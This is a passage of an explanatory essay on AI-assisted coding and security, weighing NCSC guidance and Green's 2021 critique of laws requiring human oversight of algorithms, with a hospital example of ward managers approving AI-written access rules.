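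Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI coding was a huge opportunity to replace manually written software that is "consistently vulnerable", though one with its own risks, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. SC Media UK's *AI coding tools must not propagate vulnerabilities, says NCSC head* reports that Horne said this depends on having safeguards from the start. For higher-risk AI agents, the NCSC wants human oversight alongside controls that the technology enforces, according to DIGIT.

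### Whether a duty to review can make things worse

A requirement for human review may do harm if it persuades an organisation to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green found that most research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and remain prone to automation bias even after training.

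Green argues that the oversight duty then gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so agencies adopt tools that are too flawed to use. He argues that it also shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the tool to the employees who operate it. For example, Detroit's police chief had admitted that a facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, but blamed sloppy investigators after one of its matches led police to arrest the wrong man.

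A vendor could advertise that its assistant lets people write security rules without expertise, but also say that a person must review every rule. If an attacker got through, the vendor and the hospital's managers could both blame the ward manager who clicked "approve". If the ward manager had no realistic chance of noticing the fault, the approval changed who was held responsible for the loss but did not reduce the expected loss.

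The comparison isn't exact, because Green's overseers judge one case at a time, often under pressure, while a reviewer of an access policy can run tests and spend a day on the review. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so human oversight doesn't always fail.

People often argue that accountability needs a named person, because nobody will retest a detection rule that no one owns, or switch it off when it causes trouble. The NCSC recommends that named individuals or groups be responsible for higher-risk AI agents, and the Home Office says teams remain fully accountable for code that AI helped to write. Naming an owner can help problems get discovered sooner, provided the owner has the time and authority to act.

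Green would also keep people in the process. Agencies would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it. They would test whether people can do so, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work, and publish the results for approval. The leaders who made the decision would be accountable.

A hospital could follow the same order on a small scale. Before letting ward managers approve policies, it could plant faults in some policies and count how many of the faulty ones the managers reject. The person who reads that count and decides to go ahead, perhaps the head of IT, would be named as responsible. Ward managers would answer only for what they can know, such as which nurses work on their ward.
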